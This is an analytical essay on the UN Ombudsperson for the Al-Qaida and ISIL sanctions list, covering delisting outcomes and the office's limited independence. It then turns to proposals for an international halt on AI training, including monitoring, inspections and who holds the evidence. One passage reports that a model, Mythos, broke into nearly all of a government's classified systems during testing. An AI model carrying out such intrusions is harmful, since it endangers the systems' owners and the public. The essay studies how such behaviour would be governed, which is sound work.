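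In 2011 the Committee removed Abousfian Abdelrazik, the Canadian who had lived in his country's embassy in Khartoum, from the sanctions list after refusing to do so in 2007. His petition reached the Committee in January, Prost presented her report on 15 November, and the Committee removed him on 30 November, according to the case list in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Update of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2018). His 2009 victory in a Canadian court may also have made the listing embarrassing to defend, but it had not unfrozen his money.

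The same case list helps separate the effect of Prost's reports from that of the voting rule. On 14 June 2011, three days before the Council introduced reverse consensus, the Committee removed Safet Ekrem Durguti and Tarek Al-Charaabi and refused a third petitioner. Under the old rule, every member had to agree to the two removals, including any that had helped list the men. Prost could not yet make recommendations, so the information and arguments in her reports were apparently enough to secure the removals.

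Jumale's case also shows why the reverse consensus rule mattered. Prost presented her report on 13 December 2011. The Committee removed six of the Al Barakaat companies two weeks later, but it did not remove Jumale and the other seventeen until 17 February 2012, 66 days after the presentation and close to the 60 days that the rule allows. The timing suggests that at least one government was not ready to delist him, ten years after he was listed and long after American investigators had failed to find a link to terrorism.

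These cases make it likely that the office caused many of the early removals, perhaps most. Nobody can say exactly how many, because some petitioners would eventually have been removed anyway, either in a later review or because their own governments had taken up their cases. The office may also have caused removals that its count leaves out. The Committee removed four people by separate decisions while their petitions were pending, and a petition may have prompted a state to drop a case it did not want to defend.

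In 2011 the Council moved 137 people to a separate Taliban list. None of them had ever petitioned Prost, so the move does not affect the count of granted petitions. But it makes the size of the Al-Qaida List a misleading measure of delisting, because these people left that list and remained under sanctions.

### Lists without an Ombudsperson

By October 2009, the Committee had decided Focal Point requests from nine individuals, three of whom came off the List. Petitioners won 29 of the first 31 cases that went through the Ombudsperson. This is the closest available comparison because the List and the Committee were the same, but the number of Focal Point cases is tiny. The new office also may not account for the whole difference, since the 2008 Kadi ruling had given European governments on the Committee a reason to be more generous with doubtful cases.

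Comparing how many people came off the Taliban and Al-Qaida lists after the 2011 split would not show how well the Focal Point worked, because governments may remove Taliban names to encourage peace talks, whether or not the evidence against the person was weak. A high rate of removal from the Taliban list could reflect those talks, and a low rate might mean only that they had failed.

Khalaf Al-Dulimi was on the Iraq sanctions list, which the Ombudsperson has never covered, and nothing came of his offer to give evidence in person. If it had been covered, the Ombudsperson would normally have interviewed him, put the allegations to him as far as states allowed, and reported his answers to the people deciding his case, though he might still have stayed on the list.

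In June 2013 Germany and Finland, supported by the like-minded states, held a panel on extending the procedure to other sanctions. Prost took part, and Somalia and Eritrea were discussed as a possible case. The office still covered only the Al-Qaida and ISIL List when the Council renewed it in 2024. The permanent members had accepted an independent reviewer where European courts were threatening their sanctions, but they did not extend the procedure to lists under less threat.

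### Has the Committee ever overridden a recommendation?

As far as the public record shows, no Ombudsperson's recommendation has been reversed. Prost in 2013, and Catherine Marchi-Uhel, the second Ombudsperson, in 2016, each reported that every decision in the preceding six months had followed the recommendation and that no case had gone to the Security Council. During Malanjum's term, the Ombudsperson's website still said that no recommendation had ever been reversed.

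The Ombudsperson's recommendations prevailed even in a case that must have been uncomfortable for the United States. In October 2017 Marchi-Uhel presented her report on Zayn al-Abidin Muhammad Hussein, better known as Abu Zubaydah, whom the United States was holding at Guantánamo Bay. The Committee removed him from the List. This did not free him, because his detention was not based on the UN sanctions.

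The Committee has been less willing to accept what the Ombudsperson wanted to tell petitioners. Until redacted reports became standard practice in 2021, a petitioner received a summary of reasons that needed the Committee's approval. In one of four cases between August 2017 and February 2018, the Committee deleted a key point of Marchi-Uhel's analysis. None of the reasons its members gave concerned security or confidential information, the only ground on which the Council had allowed them to change the text. The petitioner received an explanation that did not match the real one.

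In another case around that time, Marchi-Uhel could not get access to the petitioner, who had no chance to hear or answer the case against him. She told the Committee that he had not received a fair process and proposed an exceptional measure to make up for it. The Committee rejected the measure.

### What governments said and did

Most of the evidence that governments came to accept the List more readily comes from the Ombudsperson's office. Marchi-Uhel wrote in 2016 that states from different regions had expressed strong support for her work, in private meetings and at debates on sanctions. Diplomats tend to be polite in such settings, and the office needs a good reputation each time the Council renews its mandate, so governments' actions are better evidence than these statements.

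In early 2016 Marchi-Uhel published a fuller account of how she weighed information and decided whether someone had broken with Al-Qaida. At a seminar that April, EU representatives said they were citing the new transparency in their submissions to the EU courts. This shows that the governments defending the List believed the Ombudsperson's office improved their case. The judges had declined in 2013 to treat the office's review as a substitute for their own, and the citations are not evidence that they had changed their minds.

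Kuwait runs a rehabilitation programme for its listed citizens, and those who complete it can petition the Ombudsperson for removal with the government's support. This is strong evidence of acceptance, because Kuwait relies on the Ombudsperson to recognise that a person has changed and on the Committee to accept the result.

States also showed concern when the office was about to fall vacant in 2021. Many governments, on the Council and outside it, asked Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, the third Ombudsperson, who would be in charge after he left. This suggests they did not think the office was for show. But the governments that asked were those that already cared about it, and he did not name them or say how many there were in his report.

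Other conduct by states is hard to reconcile with strong support for the Ombudsperson's work. In 2021 a petitioner's home state told Kipfer Fasciati that its authorities would prevent him from meeting the petitioner if he travelled there, so he had to interview the man by video. More states were also leaving requests for information unanswered.

There is even less evidence of what the UN's human rights experts think of the office. In 2008, in the Sayadi and Vinck case, Sir Nigel Rodley complained that the Council had no procedure for an impartial assessment of the facts. The Council created one fourteen months later, so that part of his complaint, at least, no longer applied in its original form. Malanjum's office met the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights in 2023, and he met Ben Saul, who held the post, in 2024. His reports list the subjects of those meetings but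 not the rapporteurs' views of the office.

The office probably also made the List easier to defend by removing the people whose cases had been the best examples for the List's critics. Abdelrazik, Jumale and Kadi all left it between November 2011 and October 2012. Their removal would have helped even if no government had changed its opinion of the procedure.

Other events could have had the same effect. The 2008–2010 review removed some doubtful names before Prost began. The rise of ISIL gave governments a serious new reason to want sanctions on individuals, and few of them objected to ISIL as a target. The office probably strengthened acceptance among the European governments that had campaigned for it, but its effect on other governments is unknown.

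### Enforcement and new names

There is no comparable record of enforcement. The office's reports cover petitions and contain no figures for money frozen or travellers stopped. Figures from before 2010 were also too patchy to serve as a baseline.

The case that enforcement improved rests mostly on reasoning. If governments had been enforcing the List reluctantly because they thought it unfair, a fairer procedure should have made them more willing. But if Cortright was right that doubts about fairness were at most a secondary cause of poor enforcement, the Ombudsperson could not have improved it much, since her office does not train border guards or draft banking laws.

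The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against terrorist financing and evaluates how countries apply them, also put pressure on governments. When his staff met the task force's executive secretary in December 2024, Malanjum welcomed its efforts to publicise the Ombudsperson's office in its country evaluations. Governments may now be more likely to tell listed people where to petition, but countries that improved their asset freezes in these years may have done so to earn a better evaluation.

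The number of lawsuits is also an imperfect measure. Listed people were already suing before the office opened, and EU judges were still ruling on such cases in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Any later fall could have happened because petitioners had found a quicker remedy, because the weak listings had been removed, or because the courts had made the law clear enough for both sides to predict the outcome.

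The only series that can be pieced together is the number of people states have proposed and the Committee has agreed to list. The Committee numbers listed individuals in order, and had reached number 307 by 14 March 2012. According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026), it gave number 438 to Abd el Hamid Salim al-Khatouni on 26 March 2026, and a United Nations notice shows number 439 four days later. That is about 130 people in fourteen years, or roughly nine a year.

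From 2005 to 2009, when governments said they were reluctant to propose names, the Committee added an average of about 21 a year. That figure includes companies and other groups, so it is not strictly comparable with the later one. ISIL rose during the later period, which should have given states many more people to propose, yet the figures show no sign that the Ombudsperson made states more eager to use the List.

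A lower number could even be a good result, because a government that expects an independent official to question its evidence may decide not to propose someone against whom it has only a rumour. The Al Barakaat branch managers would have been much harder to list if the officials preparing the case had known they would one day have to explain it to Prost. But a lower number could also reflect a loss of interest in the List, or disagreements among Committee members that stopped proposals from succeeding, and the numbers don't show which.

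## 2015–2026: Resignations, vacancies and the limits of the office's independence

The Ombudsperson can persuade states and courts only if they believe that nobody else dictates the recommendations. The Council has barred the Ombudsperson from taking instructions from any government, but the Ombudsperson's contract, staff and travel money depend on the UN Secretariat. By 2023 Richard Malanjum, the fourth Ombudsperson, was telling the Committee that these arrangements did not fully guarantee the office's independence.

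### A reviewer on a consultant's contract

The UN hires the Ombudsperson as a consultant. In *Remarks of Ombudsperson, Mr. Richard Malanjum*, Malanjum (2023) told the Committee that the UN therefore applies the same guidelines to him as to the members of its expert panels. These guidelines place him under the overall management of the Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs, part of the Secretariat. The department provides "substantive advice, guidance and support" and evaluates consultants' "suitability for continued service".

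This supervision is ordinary for a panel member who writes reports on how states apply an embargo, but under it officials may advise the Ombudsperson on the substance of his work and then help decide whether he keeps his job. The department also includes the branch that provides secretarial services to the Council's committees. Malanjum thought most people who read the guidelines would conclude that the executive controlled his office.

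In principle the Ombudsperson serves a fixed term, but Malanjum said he received a series of contracts of varying length, with no guarantee of another. Judges usually have secure terms so that they can rule against powerful parties without risking their jobs. An Ombudsperson waiting for a new contract lacks that security when recommending the removal of a name that a permanent member wants to keep.

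In *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, Guterres (2024) told the Council that he had reappointed Malanjum until 13 February 2027, the longest he could serve under UN rules. A cap on service can help independence, because someone who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please anyone. But it works only if the person's position is secure until then, and Malanjum's was not. Nine months after the letter, he reported that his position had become more uncertain, because his contract depended on approval of the budget and the Secretariat could not guarantee funding for longer periods.

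Consultants also do not receive a *laissez-passer*, the UN's own travel document. Malanjum told the Committee that several states do not recognise UN privileges and immunities without one. The Ombudsperson may visit a country to question its security service and then interview a man that service regards as a terrorist. If the authorities do not recognise the Ombudsperson's immunity, he has less protection against being questioned or having his papers searched.

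### Two staff and no control of the travel money

In 2023 the office consisted of Malanjum and two staff members from the department. He had no formal authority to manage them, although they supported him on confidential cases. Malanjum acknowledged that by September 2024 the Secretariat was increasingly letting him manage them independently, but he still did not have full autonomy.

The office has had its own budget since 2019, but Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, Malanjum's predecessor, complained that the department had to approve every trip in advance. Malanjum repeated the complaint in 2023, though he said that nobody had yet blocked or impeded his travel. He objected that the arrangement looked like a conflict of interest and could lead to a real one.

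At some point between September 2024 and March 2025, the UN was short of cash, and the Secretariat told Malanjum that it had no money for a trip he needed to make for a pending case. He cancelled interviews with the petitioner and a character witness, as well as meetings with the authorities in the capital, and could not finish his report on time. At his suggestion, the Committee extended the dialogue by two months. The money arrived in that time and he made the trip.

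The published dates suggest that this was case 110. Malanjum finished gathering information for it on 8 August 2024 and submitted his report on 31 January 2025, almost two months after the normal limit for the dialogue, even with its one extension. His reports in cases 109 and 111 met the limit. In late March 2025, case 110 was the only one with a report awaiting a decision. On 9 June, according to the UN Security Council, the Committee removed someone from the List after considering the Ombudsperson's report. That person was almost certainly the petitioner in case 110, so the shortage of money probably kept them under sanctions for longer than necessary.

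Malanjum considered the process fair because the petitioner had agreed to the extension and the delay was not disproportionate. That agreement is weak evidence of fairness, though, because the alternative may have been a decision without an interview. Malanjum insisted that the extension should not become a precedent. In March 2025, he warned that the UN was again restricting travel. Slow translation was also delaying his decisions on whether to accept new petitions.

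### The case for the Secretariat and the Council

The cash crisis affected the whole Secretariat, and there is no sign that anyone used it to influence a case. Officials found the money within two months and funded the office's other trips for pending cases in that period. The UN also has to account for its travel spending, and advance approval is a normal way to do that. Malanjum told the Committee that no party had ever approached him, directly or indirectly, about how to do his work or what to recommend.

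The Secretariat had also taken informal measures to make the office more independent in its daily work, and in November 2023 its representative promised the Committee that it would explore further measures. The Council's earlier resolutions had asked the Secretariat to "continue to strengthen" the office. In 2024 the Council asked for the office to be strengthened "further" and mentioned resources for translation.

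Malanjum accepted that the officials he dealt with meant well, but he was concerned that the measures relied on their goodwill and had no institutional basis, so their successors could drop them. A High-Level Review of UN sanctions had proposed in 2015 that the Ombudsperson's contract and administrative support be specific to the role and include institutional protections. The Group of Like-Minded States, which had campaigned for the office, held the same view. Malanjum was still asking for different contracts in 2023.

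The best type of contract is not obvious. An ordinary staff job would solve the problem of travel documents, but it would put the Ombudsperson under the Secretary-General's authority. Malanjum wanted a contract suited to a "quasi-judicial" role, which implies a secure term and control over the office's own staff and trips.

Malanjum also worried about how independent the office appeared. In a 2022 briefing published by the United Nations, he had said that greater independence, "perceived or otherwise", would win more trust from potential petitioners and from national and regional courts. In 2023 he warned the Committee that the office could lose the recognition it had gained from European judges, and cited a 2016 EU ruling against Mohammed al-Ghabra, one of the men in the *Ahmed* case. He said the judges had recognised the Ombudsperson, rather than national or regional courts, as the appropriate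 place for delisting requests. That interpretation is generous, given that the Court of Justice found in its 2013 Kadi judgment that the UN procedure still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. But if judges had begun to rely on the office, as he believed, evidence that the Secretariat controlled it would give them a reason to stop.

### Five holders and the gaps between them

The office has no deputy, so nobody can take over when the Ombudsperson leaves. Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-CJ Richard Malanjum now UN Security Council’s Ombudsperson* (2022) gives the years the first three Ombudspersons served, and Malay Mail (2022) gives the date Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, started work.

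| Ombudsperson | In office | Vacancy beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Kimberly Prost | July 2010 to 2015 | Almost seven months after the Council created the post |
| Catherine Marchi-Uhel | 2015 to 2017 | Not clear from the years alone |
| Daniel Kipfer Fasciati | 2018 to 2021 | Began in 2017 and ended in 2018 |
| Richard Malanjum | 14 February 2022 to 1 October 2025 (planned) | At least six weeks |
| Vera Ngassa | Start date unclear | Unclear |

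A vacancy does more harm to petitioners than to the states that want to keep them on the List. Staff can write letters and collect replies, but only the Ombudsperson can make a recommendation, and the sanctions continue until she does.

By 16 December 2021, the office had accepted 99 petitions and submitted 93 comprehensive reports (United Nations, 2021). Up to three of the other six cases needed no report because the Committee had delisted the petitioners while their cases were open. At least three petitioners were therefore still waiting for a report shortly before Kipfer Fasciati left, and the post stayed vacant into February 2022.

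Malanjum had warned in September 2024 that any such gap would put the staff's independence at risk. With no Ombudsperson or deputy, the staff who hold the confidential files answer only to the department.

He tried to prevent another gap by giving the Secretariat time to recruit a successor. He sent his resignation letter to the Secretary-General on 4 March 2025 and left almost seven months later, on 1 October, more than sixteen months before his term was due to end.

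His March 2025 report to the Council gives no reason for the resignation. The chapter that mentions it also describes the cancelled trip, the slow translations and the uncertain contract. These may have contributed, but he did not link them to his departure, and having retired as chief justice in 2019, he could have had other reasons to leave.

Malanjum's office sent the petition in case 112 to the Committee on 12 March 2025, eight days after he resigned. Gathering information had taken six months in each of the previous three cases. At that pace, the dialogue would have begun in mid-September, less than three weeks before he left. A successor would probably have had to question the petitioner or rely on another person's impression of him. Malanjum told the petitioner about his resignation and how it would affect the case.

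The successor appears to be Ngassa, who has worked as a prosecutor and judge in Cameroon for more than 36 years. *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson*, a report in the Cameroonian newspaper The Sun, announced her appointment but gave no start date. The office was still operating in 2026, since a United Nations (2026) list includes its report to the Council on the period from 16 December 2025 to 14 July 2026. Neither that report nor the seven removals of May 2026 proves that cases were progressing.

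### A mandate that can lapse while the sanctions continue

The Security Council must keep renewing the office's mandate. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson lists six renewals from 2011 to 2021, and the seventh, in June 2024, runs until 17 June 2027. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2024), the Council planned the 2024 vote for 10 June, a week before the previous mandate expired, and the same draft extended the Monitoring Team's mandate.

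The sanctions have had no time limit since 2002, but the Ombudsperson's mandate must be renewed periodically. A single permanent member could therefore end the independent review by vetoing the next renewal, and every name would stay on the List. Such a veto would make the sanctions harder to defend in European courts, because their defenders could no longer say that listed people had someone independent to turn to. It might also end the Monitoring Team's mandate. No permanent member has vetoed a renewal, although Russia abstained in 2024.

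Mandate renewals have also helped the office, since both reverse consensus and the compulsory redacted reports came in resolutions that extended it. A permanent mandate would be safer, but reformers would lose a fixed date by which the permanent members have to negotiate. In 2024 the Council adopted several of Malanjum's proposals and, to his regret, left out several others.

### What a petition cannot achieve

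Even a fully independent Ombudsperson could act only after a name goes on the List. Someone wrongly listed today would have to find out about the office and petition it, and would probably spend more than a year with his assets frozen.

The Ombudsperson also cannot award compensation, because her recommendation concerns only whether the name stays on the List. Suppose a shop owner loses his business during three years of sanctions, and the Ombudsperson then finds no credible basis for the listing. The freeze ends, but the UN procedure does not compensate him for the shop, and the result does not prove that the Committee was wrong to list him. He could sue the state or the EU institution that froze his money, if a court there will hear him. Such a claim may fail even when the judges find a violation, as Khalaf Al-Dulimi's did at the European Court of Human Rights.

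The office still covers only one List. People on the Council's other lists have to use the Focal Point, which the Council strengthened in 2024 through resolution 2744. That change may give them more chance to be heard, but they still cannot benefit from reverse consensus.

The narrow scope makes some sense from the permanent members' point of view. When a list is connected with a civil war or a nuclear programme, the Council may want to offer removal in return for a concession, and an independent reviewer who removed names on the evidence could weaken its bargaining position. But this argument treats the freeze as a means of pressure, which is hard to reconcile with the Council's position that sanctions are preventive measures based on what a person does.

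### Syria's president leaves the List

The Council can also remove names from the Al-Qaida and ISIL List for political reasons, without the Ombudsperson. Ahmed al-Sharaa led Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an armed group that grew out of Al-Qaida's Syrian affiliate. In December 2024 the group led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and al-Sharaa became Syria's president while still under UN sanctions.

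On 6 November 2025 the Council removed him and one other person from the List in resolution 2799. According to a UN press release reposted by VisionFund (2025), a microfinance organisation, delegates widely welcomed efforts to lift all obstacles to Syria's economic recovery. On 27 February 2026 the Committee removed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham as well.

An Ombudsperson might well have concluded that al-Sharaa had broken with Al-Qaida and recommended removing him from the sanctions list, but her test would not have covered his country's need for investment, which the Council was free to consider. Sanctions on a head of state can discourage banks and companies from dealing with his whole country, so there was a good argument for acting quickly.

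Getting off the List is harder for an ordinary petitioner than for a president. The Council can vote to remove a listed president on whatever grounds its members find persuasive, while Yassine Chekkouri's removal took fourteen months and a report on the evidence against him.

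## 2024–2026: Proposals for an international halt on AI training and the evidence they would rest on

An AI halt is an internationally ordered stop to the training of certain AI systems. An AI halt body would decide when the stop begins, which systems it covers and when it ends, much as the Committee decides who goes on the List and who comes off. No such body exists as of December 2026. In September, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, argued that voluntary pledges should eventually lead to an international enforcement body. The same month, Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

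In 2023 Miotti and Wasil, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Most plans since then have relied on counting floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Models trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable, so the plans set a threshold above which stricter rules apply. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared the thresholds and found that they ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

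### A halt run by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Two models already released, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four or five times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

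This halt would apply to every developer once the treaty took effect, so starting it would require no evidence against any particular one. It could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once researchers had spent years building a record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

A Coalition Technical Body would monitor permitted training runs. If it found "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could order a pause until it thought it safe to continue. If a developer trained a model above the limits without authorisation, the treaty would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove its intentions.

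The Technical Body would sit under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto the Technical Body's decisions, and the Council could take new decisions only if both agreed. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve each monitored run in writing before it began. China could therefore prevent an American run by withholding approval, but the United States could veto an order to pause the run once it had started. Inspections of suspected sites would also need both countries' consent, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

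A state with "credible evidence" of an illegal project could act without the Executive Council. It would normally try sanctions first, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb the hardware. It would have to publish a statement of what it was attacking and when it would stop, but not the evidence. The Council would review the attack afterwards. If the Council's usual voting rule applied, it could not find against the United States or China without that country's own vote.

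The Technical Body would give the United States and China everything it received. Other governments would see much less, although the Executive Council could invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive material. The head of the Technical Body could publish details if that might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

Only states could use the dispute procedure. A government could complain to another that it thought was misapplying the treaty, and the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer. An unresolved complaint would go to the Executive Council. A company whose training run the Technical Body had paused would have to persuade its government to take up the case, as people on the sanctions list had to do before the Focal Point opened. Researchers and organisations could ask the Technical Body to clarify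 or change the boundaries of banned research, but the articles on training and disputes give them no right to contest a pause.

Scher and colleagues set short deadlines because they expect AI to change quickly and hope governments will wait for a ruling before they attack. The need for speed is a good reason to order a pause in a training run without a hearing, but a weaker reason to deny the developer a hearing afterwards, because the run would stay paused while someone considered the objection.

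### Pausing after an audit, or by changing the chips

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead. Developers could keep developing models above a compute threshold, but auditors would examine their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

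Evidence would matter more here than under the MIRI draft, because a halt would depend on a judgment about a particular developer. The auditors would need to see the developer's test results and security arrangements. The abstract describes the auditors' work and the power to pause but mentions no appeal.

Other plans would control the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training above a critical threshold, either by restricting access to chips or by controlling how operators configure them. Members of the same research group describe a newer version, the "hardwired pause", in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, and instead make chips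 that can only run approved models. Governments would phase out the older chips.

The group believes such a pause could last a decade or more, because a few suppliers control the machines and materials that chipmakers need. It would also leave fewer decisions to appeal, since the rule would apply to every buyer and nobody would have to show that one company's model was dangerous. Governments would still need evidence to catch anyone who trained on hidden chips.

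### What companies and governments had accepted by December 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026), the company thought a real pause would require companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

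Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since been more cautious about a pause. In September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-step plan. Companies would embed outside experts as evaluators, with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

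That argument is strongest against a pause that China did not join. The blogger thezvi read it that way in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. Amodei also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, which would be reasons to oppose even a universal halt.

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic's CEO proposed that American authorities be able to block a model's release, training or internal use, under a clear procedure, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to society. The power would come from a national law, so a company could presumably challenge a decision in an American court. No international proposal described here gives developers a comparable way to challenge a decision.

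Hours after the second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass humans. Companies would have to show that they could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

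Governments had accepted even less. President Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. In September, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The two countries had agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. A hotline could help them handle an accident but would not give either country the power to stop the other's training.

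The nearest thing to a halt order came from the US government acting alone. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security risks and used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release too. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The order restricted access, not training, but it shows how a company might get a halt lifted without a formal appeal. Anthropic could negotiate because it was a large company dealing with its own government, and a small foreign developer might not get the same chance.

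### Intelligence about a secret training run

A state that accused another of training a banned model would probably rely partly on intelligence. Scher and colleagues list power consumption, supply-chain records, satellite images and whistleblowers among the ways to find hidden chips. The accusing state would have the same reasons for secrecy as the states that proposed names for the List. For example, if it revealed that a building used too much electricity at night, the other government might work out which engineer was the source.

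Scher and colleagues suggest that parts of the Technical Body might adopt the practices of intelligence-sharing agreements, under which the recipient needs the supplier's permission to pass material on. They acknowledge that this rule can keep material even from oversight bodies.

An accused state would be in much the same position as a person on the sanctions list, because the accuser would hold the evidence. But an allegation about a data centre is easier to check than one about a person's loyalties. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's request. Both the accuser and the accused would approve the inspectors, who could report only what was relevant to the treaty. An innocent government could clear itself by letting them in, without seeing the intelligence, as long as the accuser had named the right building.

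How often such accusations would arise depends on how easy it is to hide a training run. Anthropic argued in June that training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The writers in Mint concede that someone might train a small model on a single computer unnoticed. But they argue that going significantly beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the owner would have to persuade the world that the chips were being used for something else.

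Both could be right because they consider runs of different sizes, but the size of a dangerous run is shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, developers could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run with 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and the draft requires no approval below 10²² FLOP. This is the main reason they would also ban research into more efficient training. If the ban failed, states would have to make accusations about smaller sites on weaker evidence.

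### Test results that could teach an attacker

A report that proves a model is dangerous may also explain how to do harm with it. If testers got a model to break into a power company's network, the full record would show which weaknesses the model exploited and in what order. The developer and any outside testers would have the record, but most governments and the public would not.

An AI developer would usually have more of the evidence than the body seeking to halt it, because the developer normally runs its own tests before anyone else does. A person on the UN sanctions list, by contrast, never saw the intelligence against him. An AI halt body would have to obtain the test results from the company it might stop, and the company would have an interest in presenting them favourably.

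Sometimes a government holds the results instead. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because the model could carry out cyberattacks. In June, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quoted General Joshua Rudd, who heads the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying that within hours the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems". The quotation leaves out which systems these were, how much access the model had at the start and what counted as breaking in.

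The general may have been right, and publishing those details could help an attacker. But an outsider cannot tell from his statement whether Mythos defeated strong defences unaided or skilled testers guided it through weak ones. Anthropic knew the model and the government knew its networks, so neither may have been able to assess the finding fully without the other. If a government gave such a finding to an AI halt body as grounds for a pause, the developer might be unable to answer it.

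Even complete test results would not always show whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer difficult biology questions but be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether access to a model helps non-experts with such a task.

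Righetti assumes that policymakers would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that their models were safe. A developer could benefit from testing and disclosing little if the AI halt body had to prove danger, but gaps in the evidence would count against the developer if it had to prove safety. The MIRI draft is stricter about access, because the Technical Body could refuse to approve a run if it did not see enough of the data.

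In the United States, Amodei's proposal has the same problem. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, objected that officials could not enforce a ban on models above a capability threshold until there were reliable ways to measure capability.

### Trade secrets

Developers also hold the code, data and methods behind their models. Much of this would help a competitor without helping anyone build a weapon. Companies already protect it from evaluators they have invited in. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised embedded evaluators employee-like access, but thezvi wrote in December that neither had fully delivered it, partly because they had intellectual property to hide.

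Secrecy also makes it hard to confirm that a developer has stopped. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January for its next model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day training began. The post still accepted that something had moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk. Penalties for lying can make a company's statements more reliable, but they do not show outsiders what it is doing in its data centres.

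A company could lose its lead over competitors if it were mistakenly halted for even a few months, or if an inspector leaked its methods. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a monitored run would have to disclose all its training code and data. The Technical Body's staff could examine them on site, with a log of who viewed what, and inspectors could not remove any storage devices. Yet the draft also requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Read literally, that would give each government the code of the other country's companies. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak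 sensitive information, but consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous. Companies that expected such a leak would probably disclose as little as they could, leaving the Technical Body with less evidence for deciding which runs to stop.

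## Which features of the Ombudsperson an AI halt body could copy

Under the MIRI draft, a developer whose training run the Technical Body had paused would be in roughly the same position as a listed person before 2006, with nobody independent to turn to. The Security Council spent almost two decades fixing this for listed people, so its record is a natural place to look for a design.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the Ombudsperson and an AI halt body. The closest work is Lang's *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law* (2023), which considers when other international bodies should imitate the office. Lang compared the office with complaint bodies for World Bank projects, labour rights and environmental treaties, and thought the model might suit organisations whose member governments single out private people or companies for adverse measures. Any lessons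 for AI are therefore inferences from the office's record, and no working halt body exists to test them.

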